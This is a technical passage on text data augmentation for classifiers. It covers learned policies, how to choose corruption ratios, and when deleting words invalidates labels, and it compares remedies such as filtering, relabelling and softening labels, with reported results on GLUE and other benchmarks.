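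Kim and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier augmentation methods on several text classification tasks and on GLUE, with larger gains when labelled data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. The approach depends on how well the similarity measure detects a change of label. "The film is good" and "The film is not good" share most of their words and their topic, so a measure of general similarity could rate them as similar despite their opposite sentiment.

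### Learned policies

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Text AutoAugment*, automated the choice of operations and ratios. Their program searches for a policy, which is a set of eight operations. Each operation has a type (such as deletion, swapping or synonym replacement), a probability of being applied, and a ratio between 0 and 0.5. To make a copy, the program picks two of the eight at random and applies them in turn.

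The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a policy that looks promising given the results so far.
2. Make augmented data with it and train BERT on them.
3. Measure the loss J on validation data.
4. Add the result to the record and update the estimate of which policies work.

For the first step, the program picks the policy P with the highest expected improvement,

EI(P) = E[max(J† − J, 0)],

where J† is a threshold taken from earlier results. The formula counts how far a policy is likely to push the loss below the threshold and ignores how far it might end up above it. To estimate this, the program divides past policies into a better and a worse group, then favours new ones that resemble the first group more than the second. A search of 200 rounds took about 4.2 hours on eight graphics processors.

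With 80 to 200 labelled training examples per dataset, the learned policies raised average accuracy over five datasets from 56.1% to 64.9%. EDA reached 61.2% and back-translation 62.6%. On the full datasets, policies found with less data raised average accuracy only from 79.8% to 80.2%.

Much of the benefit did not depend on the search. In a separate comparison over six small or unbalanced training sets, Ren and colleagues also drew a random policy for each text. Average accuracy was 56.3% without augmentation, 63.8% with random policies and 66.5% with learned ones. Random policies provided nearly three-quarters of the gain from learned policies, although the cap of 0.5 on every ratio had ruled out the most destructive policies.

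The policies also show that the data only loosely determine the ratio. The table lists the deletion operations the search selected for each dataset. The last column is calculated from their ratios and the probability that the program applies them.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Deletion ratios in the policy | Average share of words deleted per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 10 | none | 0% |
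| SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 19 | 0.22 | 2.4% |
| Yelp (two classes) | 139 | 0.02, 0.49 | 1.4% |
| Yelp (five classes) | 141 | 0.15, 0.27, 0.32, 0.47 | 18% |
| IMDB | 326 | 0.05 | 0.9% |

It makes sense not to delete words in TREC, because removing "who" or "where" from a 10-word question may obscure its type. Otherwise, the ratios do not follow text length. The two Yelp datasets contain reviews of almost the same length, yet one policy deletes about 13 times as much as the other. If anything, five-class ratings should tolerate less deletion, because removing one "very" could change the rating.

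A likely explanation is that many policies work about equally well and the search picks among them partly by chance. The validation sets contained only 60 to 150 examples. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 60 examples is 5.2 points. The search used the loss, which carries more information than accuracy, but the estimates must still have been noisy. When Ren and colleagues applied a policy learned on one dataset to another, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on average, which also suggests that the exact settings matter little.

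Learned policies and back-translation produced copies with the same average similarity to the originals (0.783) and almost the same variety (0.566 and 0.564, measured by the share of distinct word pairs). Models trained on the two sets of copies still differed in accuracy by 2.3 points, so these two measures could not replace training and testing a model.

### In-distribution tuning for an out-of-distribution goal

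Most of these sweeps use data from the same source as the training data to choose r, although a major aim of corruption is to improve accuracy on data from other sources. Chen and colleagues, for example, chose HiddenCut's ratio and pool size on GLUE development sets and then tested only those values on challenge sets.

A sweep evaluated only on in-distribution data can miss large effects on OOD accuracy. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with three spurious cues, training at r = 0.5 caused errors on under 1% of reviews from the training distribution, but on about half of those from a site where the cues usually pointed to the wrong label. A sweep evaluated on the training distribution would show an almost flat curve.

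Xu and colleagues scored the same language identification models on Spanish-English text and on the unseen Nepali-English pair. For mBERT, a masking ratio of 0.1 was best on both, but a high ratio lowered the score much more on the unseen pair. Compared with no masking, a ratio of 0.5 lowered the score by 0.4 points on Spanish-English and by 6.1 points on Nepali-English.

The other two models did best at higher ratios on the new language pair than in-distribution. For Qwen, the best ratio was 0.3 in-distribution and 0.5 on the new pair, but using 0.3 on the new pair would have been only 0.01 points worse. For TinyLlama, 0.1 and 0.2 tied in-distribution, while 0.3 was best on the new pair. Using 0.1 there would have reduced the gain by 0.8 points, to 2.2. In this experiment, tuning in-distribution found a useful ratio for all three models, though not always the best one. The experiment covers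 only one task and one new language pair, so the best ratios could differ more elsewhere.

Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues (2023) argue in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* that OOD accuracy requires stronger augmentation than in-distribution accuracy does. They used five image datasets, each containing several domains, such as photographs and drawings or cameras in different places. They trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. Widening the range of alterations raised average accuracy from 64.7% to 65.0%. Most of this gain came from OfficeHome, which improved by 0.9 points. Three of the other datasets changed by 0.1 points or less, and the fifth gained 0.5 points, which was within its margin of error. Stronger alterations were mostly harmless in these tests, but the evidence that OOD accuracy requires them is weak.

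Because some of the stronger alterations made images unrecognisable, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues let a program choose between a weak and a strong copy of each image. In one version, it scores a copy x̃ by

R(x̃) = (1 − λ) ℓ_current(x̃) − λ ℓ_average(x̃),

where ℓ_current is the loss of the model in training, ℓ_average is the loss of a second model whose weights are a running average of the first one's, and λ sets the balance between them. The program uses the strong copy if its score is at least as high as that of the weak one. This favours copies that are hard for the current model but that the steadier average model still classifies correctly, much like the "difficult but not too different" rule for text. It also removes the need to find a single strength that suits every example.

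Developers can also choose the ratio r for text by leaving out a whole domain. A developer with four kinds of review could train on books and films, choose the ratio that does best on restaurants, and measure the final accuracy on the fourth kind. The fourth kind is necessary because the restaurant score was used to choose the ratio and so overstates its accuracy, as the best score in an MNLI sweep does.

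## When the original label no longer holds

In the sweeps for Cutoff and HiddenCut, high removal ratios helped less than low ones. The usual explanation is that higher ratios removed the evidence for the label from more of the augmented copies. How often this happens depends on how a text expresses its label, and the harm depends on the task and on whether the model can detect that something is missing.

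### Three kinds of failure

A word is decisive if removing it changes the correct label or leaves it undetermined. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a reading test, in which a passage says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, trained before a match. The question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" has one correct answer, but if the word "Broncos" is removed from the question, the passage supports two.

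The table compares this failure with two others. The original label is in brackets.

| Failure | Original | Copy | Correct answer for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is undetermined | "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" (Stanford University) | "Where did the ▢ practice for the Super Bowl?" | either team's training ground |
| The label has changed | Premise: "The nurse did not sign the form." Hypothesis: "The nurse signed the form." (contradiction) | Premise: "The nurse did sign the form." | entailment |
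| The task no longer applies | "Her father wrote her a letter." (grammatical) | "▢ father ▢ her ▢ letter." | none, because a string with gaps is not a sentence |

As before, f(x) is the correct label of a text x, and T(x) is its corrupted copy. In the first row, the copy is compatible with more than one label, though some may be more likely than others. In the second, f(T(x)) has a definite value that differs from f(x). In the third, f is not defined for T(x), so any label is arbitrary.

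### How often the evidence disappears

Suppose that a text contains k one-word cues, any of which is enough to settle the label, and that the program removes each word independently with probability r. The label loses all its support only if every cue disappears, which has probability

rᵏ.

| r | One cue | Two cues | Three cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
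| 0.4 | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |

A text with three cues is fairly safe even at r = 0.4, but its risk of losing all three is 19 times as high as at r = 0.15. Token cutoff removes a fixed number of tokens, which makes this loss slightly rarer. Removing 3 of 20 tokens deletes all three cue words in 1 copy in 1,140, or 0.09%, and removing 8 deletes them all in 4.9% of copies.

Many cues are phrases, such as "not good" or "fell asleep", that stop working if any of their words is missing. With k cues of m words each, the probability that none survives is

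(1 − (1 − r)ᵐ)ᵏ.

Suppose each word is corrupted independently with probability r, and the label depends on two-word cues. At r = 0.15, the probability that every cue has at least one corrupted word is 28% with one cue and 2.1% with three. At r = 0.4, these probabilities rise to 64% and 26%.

With span cutoff, the risk also depends on where the cue is. In a 20-token text at r = 0.1, the span is two tokens long and has 19 possible positions. A token in the middle falls within two of them, so it has a 2/19 (11%) chance of being removed. At r = 0.4, the span is eight tokens long and has 13 possible positions. A token in the middle then has an 8/13 (62%) chance of being removed, but the first token has a 1/13 (8%) chance.

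A long span can also remove several cues at once. The film review used earlier has two clear signs of approval, "loved" and "laughed", four tokens apart:

"The plot is thin and the ending drags but I loved the cast and laughed from start to finish."

At r = 0.1, no span is long enough to include both words. At r = 0.4, 4 of the 13 spans do, so both disappear in 31% of copies, compared with 15% for token cutoff at the same ratio. One of those four spans runs from "but" to "from". If the program closes the gap, the copy reads:

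"The plot is thin and the ending drags start to finish."

This is a fluent negative review with a positive label.

### What a wrong label teaches

Suppose that several training examples can produce the same damaged text, and that a share q of them are positive. If the model gives that text a probability p of being positive, its average cross-entropy is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. The model therefore learns how often such a text came from a positive example. If "The service was ▢ slow" comes from a negative review 80% of the time, the best prediction is 80% negative. That is a sensible answer, even though one label in five seems to contradict the rest.

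This does little harm as long as the gap is visible, because an intact review has no gap and the model can treat it differently. The model cannot separate the two completely, however, because the same weights process both. The probability q also reflects any spurious cues in the remaining words, as in the earlier example where some copies lost the sentiment cue but kept the genre.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked, even though people could find nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. The patterns the models used were statistically valid within the benchmark, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem. Randomly dropping parts of the input during training helped reduce it, perhaps because the models could no longer rely on any small group of pixels being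 available.

Deletion that closes the gap is more harmful, because the damaged text can be identical to a real sentence. For example, a training set might contain 50 negative reviews that say "It is not worth watching" and 5 positive ones that say "It is worth watching". The program makes one copy of each review and deletes each word in the copies independently with probability 0.15. It removes only "not" from a negative review with probability 0.15 × 0.85⁴, or 7.8%, which produces on average about 3.9 copies of "It is worth watching" with a negative label. The same sentence has a positive label in the 5 originals and in about 2.6 unchanged copies. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the model assigns "It is worth watching" a 66% probability of being positive. Without the copies, or with a visible gap in place of "not", the best probability would be 100%.

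If the plain sentence were as common as the negated one, the mislabelled copies would make up only 5% of the plain sentence's occurrences. The damage is greatest for phrases that writers mostly use in the negative.

### Equal confidence in unequal texts

A consistency loss can do harm even when the corrupted input shows where text was removed. Cross-entropy allows the model to make a confident prediction for an intact review and an uncertain one for a copy that has lost the evidence for its label. The consistency loss penalises this difference, although the difference is correct.

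Suppose the corrupted copies of a group of clear reviews, half of them positive, are all reduced to the same uninformative text. The right prediction for that text is 50% positive. With cross-entropy alone, the loss is lowest when the model's confidence in the correct label of each intact review approaches 100%. Adding the Jensen-Shannon loss lowers this optimal confidence to about 96% at a weight of β = 1, and to 81% at β = 3. Real copies are rarely all this uninformative, so the usual effect is smaller, but it may still have contributed to the dip in MNLI accuracy that Shen and colleagues found at β = 3.

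A corrupted copy that suggests the wrong label can change which label the model chooses, whereas lower confidence alone does not. In the film review that mentions a thin plot, removing "loved" and "laughed" makes the copy look negative, so the consistency loss pulls the prediction for the intact review towards negative. The loss would also train the model to give "not worth watching" and "worth watching" the same label, and so to ignore "not".

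The model can also reduce the loss by becoming more confident about the copy. If the remaining words contain a spurious cue such as genre, using that cue brings the two predictions closer together.

### Sentiment and acceptability

Tasks differ in how many words indicate the label. In their survey of augmentation with few labels, Chen and colleagues argue that several words often indicate the class in news and topic classification, so dropping a few does not affect it. The same is true of many film reviews, but less so of the short sentences in SST-2, and it is not true where sentiment depends on one detail. Chen and colleagues, who developed HiddenCut, discuss the sentence "I would rate 8 stars out of 20". Its label is negative, but changing "20" to "10" makes it positive, and hiding the number leaves the rating unclear.

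The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, which can depend on almost any word. "Her father wrote her a letter", an example in the survey by Pluščec and Šnajder, is still grammatical without the second "her", but not without "wrote". Deleting a word can also make an ungrammatical sentence grammatical, as when the second "the" is removed from "The dog the barked".

Cutoff leaves a visible gap, so a reader can only judge whether some word would complete the sentence correctly. The original word always would if the sentence was grammatical, but if it was ungrammatical, the gap may hide the mistake. Cutoff should therefore damage CoLA's labels less than deletion does, especially because most of CoLA's sentences are grammatical.

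The results fit this but are too noisy to confirm it. With ten labelled examples per class, the survey found a Matthews correlation (on a scale of 100) of 12.9 without augmentation, 12.4 with Cutoff and 7.1 with random deletion. The margin of error for random deletion was 16.6. All ten augmentation methods scored below the baseline. The survey attributes this to the methods being designed to preserve meaning rather than grammar.

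The table gives Shen and colleagues' results for RoBERTa-base on full training sets. RTE is a small inference dataset with two labels.

| Task | No Cutoff | Token cutoff | Feature cutoff | Span cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.8 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| CoLA (acceptability) | 63.6 | 64.1 | 63.6 | 64.7 |
| MNLI (inference) | 87.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| RTE (inference) | 78.7 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
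| QQP (paraphrase) | 91.9 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

The HiddenCut paper warns that span cutoff might change the correct labels in CoLA, yet span cutoff still raised the CoLA score by 1.1 points. HiddenCut, which leaves traces of the removed words, scored 66.2. Invalid labels may have limited span cutoff's gain.

### Inference and similarity

In natural language inference, the effect of deleting words depends on the original label and on whether the words come from the premise or the hypothesis. The premise in these examples is "Two women are singing outdoors at night."

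| Hypothesis | Original label | Deletion | Correct label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two women are singing at night." | entailment | "at night" from the hypothesis | entailment |
| "Two women are singing at night." | entailment | "at night" from the premise | neutral |
| "Two women are singing for money." | neutral | "for money" from the hypothesis | entailment |
| "Two women are singing indoors." | contradiction | "indoors" from the hypothesis | entailment |

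Removing detail usually weakens a statement, which makes a hypothesis easier to entail but means that a premise entails less. Negation reverses this. For example, "He did not buy a car" is a stronger claim than "He did not buy a red car".

Feng and colleagues give a real example in which deleting words from the hypothesis removes a contradiction. The premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is that two men are dancing. The hypothesis fits the premise once it is reduced to "dancing", but the model they tested still predicted a contradiction with 71% confidence.

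In their survey, Chen and colleagues found it surprising that methods such as random deletion did best on inference, where changing a few words can easily change the label. But in their experiments with ten examples per class, the MNLI scores ran from 32.6% to 35.5%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. These scores can't show whether the corrupted copies' labels were still correct, because the models had learned almost nothing from the originals. The gains in the table for full training sets are better evidence that Cutoff can help despite some invalid labels, though the largest, 3.6 points on RTE, is only about 10 of 277 evaluation examples.

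Deleting words can make similarity scores inaccurate by different amounts. In STS-B, removing the last word from both "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing a flute" makes the two sentences identical, so the correct score rises to the maximum. Most deletions would change the score by less, but removing almost any content word could change it slightly. Inaccurate scores might explain why none of the three forms of Cutoff improved on the STS-B baseline of 91.2. However, results on QQP barely improved either, although its labels are only yes or no. The measure for STS-B is also a rank correlation, which depends on the order of the model's scores, so a bias that raised all scores equally would not affect it.

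### Translation

In translation, the label is a whole sentence, so part of it can become wrong while the rest stays correct. Removing "dog" from the English input but leaving "Hund" in the German translation trains the model to produce a word with no counterpart in the input.

Shen and colleagues removed tokens from both the source and target sentences and measured translation quality in BLEU. They trained the standard Transformer, which has six encoder layers and six decoder layers.

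| Training method | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.2 | 34.4 |
| Adversarial training | 28.4 | 35.2 |
| Cutoff with cross-entropy only | 28.9 | 36.7 |
| Cutoff with the consistency loss | 29.1 | 37.6 |

Cutoff's gain in English-to-German translation depends on the baseline. The Transformer's developers reported 27.3, but a later run of the same design scored 28.2 under the evaluation settings that Shen and colleagues used, so the 0.9-point gain over that run is the fairer estimate of Cutoff's effect. In German-to-English translation, the best earlier system in their comparison scored 37.2, and Cutoff exceeded that score only with the consistency loss.

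They give no scores for the initial experiments in which token cutoff worked best. They suggest that removing spans leaves too large a mismatch between the two sentences.

Removing spans seems to create about as much mismatch between a sentence and its translation as removing scattered tokens. Suppose that both sentences have 20 tokens, matched one to one in the same order, and that the program removes two tokens from each. On average, about 1.8 of the two missing source tokens still have their translations in the target sentence, whichever way the program removes them. But the model can guess scattered words more easily, because a single missing word usually still has both its neighbours, while a missing phrase may leave nothing from which to reconstruct it.

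### Human checks of altered text

A label still holds if competent readers would still assign it, so the most direct check is to ask them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* for text that programs had altered to fool classifiers. Five people judged each example, and it passed if at least four chose the original label.

Wang and colleagues' detailed figures do not support their statement that around 90% of the altered examples either changed the meaning or misled people as well as models. For SST-2, they used five methods of altering words, and 89.6% of the resulting examples failed to reach the final benchmark. However, 61.5% of the original pool dropped out because they did not fool all the models, which does not show whether their labels still held. Another 16.0% failed an automatic check that, among other things, excluded examples with more than 15% of their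 words changed. Annotators rejected only 12.0% of the pool.

The first three columns of figures below give rounded shares, recalculated to include only the examples that people judged. The last column gives the accuracy of the annotators' majority vote on unaltered examples.

| Task | No agreement | Agreement on a different label | Original label confirmed | Majority vote correct on unaltered text |
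|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36% | 18% | 47% | 95% |
| MNLI | 45% | 26% | 29% | 85% |
| RTE | 32% | 26% | 42% | 92% |
| QNLI | 52% | 18% | 30% | 91% |
| QQP | 37% | 31% | 32% | 90% |

Failure to agree among annotators roughly corresponds to an undetermined label, and agreement on a different label to a changed one. Some of the failures would have happened anyway, since the annotators' majority label was wrong on 15% of unaltered MNLI examples. The selection of examples also inflates the failure rate, because annotators saw only those that fooled several models, and a model that correctly predicts a changed label counts as fooled.

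On SST-2, people confirmed the original label for 78% of the examples altered with typing errors, but for only 37% of those in which a program had replaced words with supposed synonyms. Readers can usually work out a misspelt word, but a replacement hides the original. This supports the idea that whether the label still holds depends on how much of the original text a reader can reconstruct, as well as on how many words change.

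Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate whether changes to reviews preserved their meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking whether two texts were "similar", because texts that differ by a few words can seem similar but mean different things. Two methods of synonym replacement scored 3.28 and 2.70, below the proposed minimum of 4. One replacement changed "riveting" to "baffling" in a description of a film. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original text in 50% of the first method's examples and 32% of the second's.

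However, a text's label can change even when its meaning doesn't. Morris and colleagues note that replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but could change the answer if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English. A review can also lose much of its meaning and remain clearly positive. Their ratings therefore don't directly measure the share of wrong labels.

Of these checks, only the one by Feng and colleagues involved removing words. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word that matters least to a model's prediction and stops before the prediction changes. It often left only one or two words. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had classified correctly and showed the originals to one group of people and the reduced versions to another.

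| Task | Human score on originals | Human score on reduced versions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Inference: entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Inference: neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Inference: contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The scores are percentages correct, except for reading comprehension, which uses F1 to give credit for partly correct answers. Scores for "neutral" hardly fell, perhaps because people chose that answer when they could not tell. The model made the same predictions for the original and damaged versions, so its accuracy on these examples was still 100%. A model's ability to classify a damaged copy is therefore poor evidence that the label still holds.

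People also compared each reduced text with one of the same length made by removing words at random, and preferred each about equally often. Random removal down to one or two words would probably confuse readers just as much. But that removes far more of the text than the ratios of 0.05 to 0.4 in the Cutoff sweep, and none of these three studies measured how many labels stay correct after random removal in that range.

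### Do invalid labels explain the fall at high ratios?

Shen and colleagues only suggest that invalid labels may explain why Cutoff helps less at high ratios. They did not check any labels, and the same fall could have other causes:

- The copies may keep their labels but be too hard to learn from, so that the model spends its capacity on texts unlike those in the test.
- Removal may restrain the weights too much. In the linear model described earlier, the penalty is proportional to r/(1 − r), which is six times as large at r = 0.4 as at r = 0.1.
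- With span cutoff, longer spans have fewer possible positions, so the copies become less varied.
- Part of the fall may be noise, given the small differences in these sweeps.

A test could separate invalid labels from these causes by keeping the copies the same and changing only their labels. Researchers would make one set of copies at r = 0.4 and have several people label each copy. They would train one model with the original labels and another with the share of people who chose each label, so a copy that half the people called positive would count as 50% positive. If the new labels restored the accuracy lost at r = 0.4, invalid labels would be the likely cause. If both models did equally badly, the copies would be the cause.

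Simply protecting the decisive words from removal would be a weaker test, because it would also make the copies easier.

In a related experiment, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, 2020) replaced words in the training texts with random ones and kept the labels. In one condition they replaced the words people had marked as the reason for the label, and in the other they replaced the rest. The table gives the approximate change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a support vector machine trained on film reviews and for BERT trained on inference.

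| Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews (OOD) | Inference | Other inference datasets (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that support the label | −11 | −28.7 | −20 | −21.3 to −31.5 |
| All the others | −10 | +1.5 | −6.2 | −2.3 to −5.5 |

Their explanation uses a linear model in which a genuine feature determines the outcome and a spurious one merely shares a hidden cause with it. If every coefficient and variance in that model is 1, and s is the variance of the noise added to the genuine feature, the best weights are

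genuine: 3/(3 + 2s), spurious: s/(3 + 2s).

Without noise, the weight is 1 on the decisive feature and 0 on the spurious one. With noise on the decisive feature, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2 at s = 1, and they approach 0 and 0.5 as the noise grows without limit. Noise on the spurious feature alone leaves them at 1 and 0. Damaging the decisive words therefore shifts weight to spurious cues, which is consistent with the much larger loss on Yelp.

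These results make it plausible that copies without their decisive words do harm, but Cutoff also trains on intact originals, from which the model can still learn those words. In the experiment, the model never saw the decisive words in their usual place, so it would have done badly even if every label had been right for the remaining text.

HiddenCut's results suggest that invalid labels are not the main problem. If they were, removing the most important words should reduce accuracy the most. On SST-2, accuracy was 94.8% without HiddenCut. With it, accuracy was 95.8% when the removed spans started at tokens with high attention, 95.4% when they started at random, and 94.6% when they started outside the high-attention group. The order was the same on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, at 93.7%, 93.5% and 93.4%, but all three beat the baseline of 92.8%.

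The best and worst choices on SST-2 differ by about 10 reviews. HiddenCut leaves traces of the removed words in other vectors, which may keep the label valid. High attention also may not identify the decisive words. When Kaushik and colleagues used attention instead of people to choose which words to replace, the two conditions no longer differed in the same way.

Morris and colleagues come closest to comparing copies by how well they preserve meaning. They tightened the rules of one synonym method until people rated its changes at about 4 out of 5, then fine-tuned BERT on 9,595 film review sentences plus altered copies from either the original or the stricter version. Over five runs, the original version's copies lowered test accuracy, while the stricter version's raised it slightly. But the original version produced 7,382 copies and the stricter one only 825, so the difference in accuracy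 could be due to the number of copies as well as their quality.

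## Handling copies whose label is doubtful

A program that corrupts text at random cannot detect which copies no longer match their label, and paying people to read every copy would defeat the purpose of augmentation. Most remedies either use a trained model to judge the copies or change what the program removes.

### Filtering

The simplest remedy is to discard suspicious copies. *Boosting Text Augmentation via Hybrid Instance Filtering Framework* (Yang and Li, 2022) introduced BoostAug, a filter that works with any augmentation method. BoostAug splits the training set into several parts and fine-tunes DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on all but two. It uses one of the remaining parts to pick the best version of the model, then makes copies of the texts in the other part and filters them with that model. It repeats these steps until it has covered every part.

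A copy must pass three checks. The model must predict the original label, its confidence must exceed a threshold, and the text must not be too improbable as language. The table gives accuracy on SST-2's 1,821 test sentences, averaged over five runs that used EDA to make the copies.

| Copies used in training | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88 | 95.07 |
| EDA, unfiltered | 91.16 | 94.07 |
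| EDA, all three checks | 92.33 | 96.09 |
| Without the label check | 92.04 | 95.06 |
| Without the confidence check | 91.16 | 95.22 |
| Without the probability check | 92.04 | 95.39 |
| All checks, but the filter model trained on the whole training set | 91.16 | 94.18 |

Unfiltered copies lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by one percentage point, while filtered copies raised it by one point, or about 19 sentences. Without the label check, the gain disappeared. The last row shows why the program splits the data. A model that has already trained on a review may predict the right label for a damaged copy from memory, so its prediction is poor evidence that the copy still supports that label.

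Yang and Li call the probability check crucial and say that accuracy was lowest without it, but in these results DeBERTa lost the least accuracy when they removed it. Their printed formula also multiplies the probabilities of the words, so natural text scores high, but their rule discards high scores. Anyone reusing the method would need to reverse either the score or the rule.

A filter also discards good copies, because the model can misclassify a copy whose label is correct. Suppose that corruption has made the label wrong for 50 of 1,000 copies, that the filter detects 40 of these, and that the model misclassifies 8% of the other 950. The filter then discards 116 copies, 76 of them correctly labelled. The share of wrong labels falls from 5% to 1.1%, but the filter also removes every valid copy that was too hard for the model to classify correctly.

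The label check removes the copies from which the model would have learned most. With two labels, any copy that passes has a cross-entropy below 0.69 under the filter model. Yang and Li report that the model was at least 95% confident about most copies, which means a loss of about 0.05 or less when the prediction is correct. A classifier much like the filter model has little left to learn from such copies.

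Filtering can strengthen a spurious cue. Suppose the training data contain 100 reviews of horror films, 80 of them negative, and one copy of each. A filter model that judges by genre alone keeps the copies of the 80 negative reviews and discards the copies of the 20 positive ones. The originals and remaining copies together are 89% negative, so genre predicts the label better than before. Yang and Li tested on data from the same source as the training data, where this would do no harm. They designed the filter to keep copies close to the natural training data, which may be the wrong aim when the test data come from elsewhere.

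### Relabelling

A developer can relabel a doubtful copy instead of discarding it. SSMBA offers this option, using a teacher model trained on the unaltered examples to classify each copy. The new model then trains on the teacher's labels, which can be either the most probable class (a hard label) or the probabilities of all the classes (a soft label). With a soft label, a copy that has lost most of the evidence for its original label can be marked as 60% positive.

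Ng and colleagues compared keeping the original label with using hard or soft labels from a teacher model, and varied the teacher's accuracy on Amazon reviews. Labels from a weak teacher reduced out-of-distribution accuracy. Results improved as the teacher did, and above a certain teacher accuracy, soft labels did better than hard or original ones. That threshold varied with the task. On Adversarial NLI, relabelling gave the best results in two of the three rounds even though the teacher was poor. SSMBA raised average accuracy on Adversarial NLI from 42.5% to 48.5% on test data from the same round as the training data, but left it at 43.8% on the other rounds.

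Soft labels may also allow heavier corruption. SSMBA with soft labels improved OOD accuracy on the Amazon reviews most at a corruption ratio of r = 0.45, and the augmented models still beat those trained without copies at r = 0.95. Cutoff's best ratios were between 0.1 and 0.2, but the comparison is rough because SSMBA also replaces the corrupted words with new ones. On natural language inference, heavy corruption pushed accuracy below the baseline.

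Any mistakes the teacher makes end up in the copies' labels. In the horror example, a teacher that labels by genre would give all 100 copies the hard label "negative", and the combined data would be 90% negative. Soft labels do less damage here. If the teacher gives each copy an 80% chance of being negative, the combined data stay 80% negative and the cue stays as strong as it was.

Relabelling suits SSMBA better than Cutoff, because SSMBA's copies are fluent text like the text the teacher was trained on. Cutoff's copies contain gaps, and a teacher that has never processed gaps may be far too confident about a text full of them. Feng and colleagues found similar overconfidence in classifiers given texts reduced to a word or two.

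### Softening the label

A developer can also lower the label's confidence by a fixed rule, without a teacher. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, did this for photographs cropped so that part of the picture was missing. If v is the share of the image still visible, the original label receives the probability

p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)ᵏ,

where p_min is the accuracy of a random guess and k sets the shape of the curve. The other labels share what is left. An intact image keeps a probability of 1, and a blank one drops to chance. Liu and colleagues chose k = 2, which resembles how people's accuracy falls as more of an object is hidden. It holds up until about half the object is covered and then drops quickly.

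Tests of the method used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With mild crops and ordinary labels, the error rate was 20.8%. Much more aggressive crops raised it by 2.2 points when the labels stayed at full confidence. Softening the labels, giving heavily cropped images less weight in the loss, and using a different distribution of crops brought the error down to 18.3%, 2.5 points below the mild-crop result. Softening the labels without changing the weights reduced the error by about 2 points. Lowering the confidence of every label by the same amount, whatever the crop, reduced it by 1.3 points, so only part of the improvement came from matching the label to the damage.

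The formula has a natural reading for text, where the visible share is v = 1 − r. In the earlier example of a text with k one-word cues, all of them disappear with probability rᵏ. If a reader can only guess once they are gone, the original label is the right answer with probability

(1 − rᵏ) + p_min rᵏ = 1 − (1 − p_min) rᵏ,

which is the same expression. The exponent is the number of redundant cues. For two equally common labels, it gives these confidences:

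| r | One cue | Two cues | Three cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 92.5% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 92% | 96.8% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 59.5% | 63.6% |

At the corruption ratios developers normally use, a label hardly needs softening if the text has several cues, but needs a good deal if it has only one. The single curve for all inputs that Liu and colleagues list among their assumptions therefore suits text badly. The rule also gives the same confidence to every copy with the same amount removed. If "the" is removed from one copy of a review and "loved" from another, both would be labelled 92% positive, which is too cautious for the first copy and too confident for the second.

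*What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) replaces the fixed curve with a measured one. Its method, AutoLabel, corrupts a validation set at each strength and compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. If the model is 95% confident on average but right only 85% of the time, AutoLabel lowers the label confidence for training copies of that strength. It repeats the adjustment after every pass through the data. *SAFLEX* (2024) learns a soft label and a weight for each copy without measuring corruption strength. It does this by solving two nested optimisation problems, one for the model and one for the labels and weights. In principle, it could give the copy without "the" a different label or weight from the copy without "loved".

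Siedel et al. (2025) found that softening labels helps less when training combines several kinds of image augmentation (*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*). In text, softening a copy's label would also conflict with a consistency loss, which penalises the model for being less confident about the copy than about the original.

### Training the model to be unsure

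Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, trained classifiers to give an uncertain answer on some damaged texts. Their concern was that a classifier might recognise articles about the company Apple by the word "apple" alone, and so misfile a sentence about eating one. They first fine-tune a model in the usual way and take the words that receive the most attention as keywords. They then train a new model with two extra losses:

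- The program masks some of the keywords, and the model has to work out the missing words from the rest of the text.
- The program masks much of the rest and leaves the keywords, and the model has to give every label the same probability.

The second loss is KL(U ‖ p), where U is the uniform distribution and p is the model's prediction. With two labels, it is zero when p = (0.5, 0.5) and 0.51 when p = (0.9, 0.1).

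Moon and colleagues also trained on the keyword-masked texts with their original labels, which is ordinary augmentation applied to the most important words. This approach did worse than having the model reconstruct those words.

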